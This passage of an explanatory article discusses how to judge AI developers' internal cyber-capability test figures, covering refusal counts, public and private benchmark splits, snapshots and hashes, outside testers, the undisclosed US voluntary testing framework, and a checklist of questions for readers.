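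The result also looks very different from the outside evidence on CWE-bench, where the same Google model scored 47.2% and a leading frontier model scored 47.8%. Google's model may be unusually good at repairing Chrome, perhaps because Google trained it on similar code. Refusals are another possible explanation, since newer competitors had refused Google's Chrome scanning test in July. If two models each repair half of the flaws they attempt, but one attempts all 130 and the other refuses 80, they produce 65 and 25 correct patches, a ratio of 2.6. Publishing the number of refusals would show which explanation is right without revealing anything about any flaw in Chrome.

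### Ways to publish part of a test

Evaluators have several options between releasing everything and releasing a single percentage. The easiest is to publish counts and conditions without the tasks. Microsoft, for example, gave the number of cases behind its recall figures for two Windows components, so readers can calculate confidence intervals. Readers can use such counts to spot a weak result, but they can't confirm a strong one because they still have to trust Microsoft's choice of cases and its matching rule.

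Releasing some tasks and holding out the rest makes a benchmark easier to check. Outsiders can inspect CWE-bench's public tasks for defects, and a model that has memorised them should do worse on the private ones. The eleven models rank similarly on the two sets, but Gemini 4 Argon leads on the public tasks with 67.8%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder tie for first on the private ones with 67.0%.

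Comparing public and private scores detects only severe contamination. Hy4 Preview had the largest gap, scoring 52.0% on the public tasks and 44.2% on the private ones. With 100 and 150 tasks, this 7.8-point gap is about 1.2 standard errors, and one of eleven models could easily show a gap that large by chance. It would need to be roughly 13 points to be statistically significant. Only Collinear AI can run the private tasks, so readers rely on it for the scores that matter most.

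Some tests change too quickly for a permanent private set. Irregular uses dated snapshots, which fix the challenges, software versions, settings and scoring rules for one round of testing. An auditor can examine the snapshot later, though outsiders still cannot see the test. Before testing any model, an evaluator could also publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if the evaluator later changed a task or an answer.

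The evaluator could also publish snapshots after a delay. Publishing an old challenge after the maintainer has disclosed its flaw would add little contamination risk and would let outsiders check past scores. The evaluator might still have to leave out the exploit.

Gated access lets chosen outsiders try the model or see the test. Google's Fairwind Program offers 3.8 Flash Cyber to trusted governments, operators of critical infrastructure and software maintainers. A maintainer could run it on old versions of its own code and calculate recall without Google's help. However, Google chooses the participants, and one that wants to keep its access may hesitate to publish a bad result. Access to the model also does not let anyone check Wiz's benchmark.

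Testing by an outside organisation is the best of these options for a decision that affects public safety. AISI and CAISI have no model to sell, and they have published counts, conditions and caveats without releasing their private tasks. However, they usually need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model without safeguards, and nobody else can rerun their private ranges. Irregular has similar expertise but partners with the developers it assesses. Its verdict on GPT-6 Astra was more cautious than OpenAI's, which suggests some independence, but a firm that needs developers' business has more to lose from a harsh report than a government institute does.

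If several outside testers use different set-ups, readers may not be able to compare their results. The Frontier Model Forum already sees this problem among developers. A shared standard for tools, budgets and attempts could solve much of it without making any task public.

### The US deadline of 1 August 2026

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* does not require public standards, although press reports in July 2026 described 1 August as a US deadline for new testing standards. President Trump signed the order on 2 June and gave agencies 60 days to complete two tasks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the deadline for those tasks as 1 August.

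The order required the agencies first to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency could designate a model as a "covered frontier model". The agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to publish anything.

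The other task was to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. A developer can ask whether its model meets the designation and give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised its voluntary AI testing framework, but it disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework met the deadline but that officials would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. An official told CBS News that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day (*Trump administration finalizes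 AI framework, official says*).

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review or even confirm that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". The public therefore knows that a review of Astra took place, but not whether the government agreed with OpenAI's Critical rating.

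The government has good reason to keep the tasks secret, since a classified test could contain software vulnerabilities and techniques that its own agencies want to protect. That reason doesn't explain the secrecy of the framework's rules. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the US has long published export-control thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She proposes a similar public threshold for AI.

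Her analogy works only in part, because a company can read the key length from its own product but has to run a test to measure a model's cyber capability. If the threshold were a score on a classified benchmark, developers could not calculate their models' scores themselves. De Mooy suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, with classified tests for the models it catches. Computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to danger, especially for a small model with specialised security training. The government could keep the tests secret and still publish the definition of a covered model, the timetable for a review and the number of reviews completed.

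### A checklist for judging an internal figure

A missing detail matters most when it could reverse the claim. These questions help a reader decide how much weight an internal figure deserves:

- **How many flaws or tasks were there?** With a count and a score, calculate a confidence interval. Without a count, do not treat a lead of a few points as established.
- **What is the baseline, and is the change in points or relative?** If the source doesn't say, work out both and use the smaller gain.
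- **Where did the tasks come from?** Check whether the developer could have trained the model or tuned its harness on them, or on earlier tasks from the same source.
- **What counted as a success?** For recall, look for the matching rule and the number of false reports. For patches, look for human review or checks against variants of the attack.
- **Were the conditions equal?** Compare the models' names and versions, tools, budgets, attempts and safeguards. Find out how the evaluator counted refusals.
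- **Who ran the test, and who owns or pays them?** Treat a subsidiary's result as the developer's own. Ask whether the tester could have published an unfavourable one.
- **Which results are missing?** A company that reports every model on the same test each time has less room to choose than one that introduces a new test with each product.
- **Does the reason for secrecy cover the missing detail?** An unpatched flaw justifies hiding the flaw, but not the name of a rival model.
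- **Does any outside test agree?** If a public benchmark shows a tie and an internal one shows a large lead, look for a difference in the tasks or conditions before accepting the lead.
- **Can you run a small test yourself?** A buyer with access to the model can try it on old versions of its own code, using flaws that it has fixed but never described publicly. Even 30 such flaws, with every false report counted, may be more useful to that buyer than an unexplained percentage.
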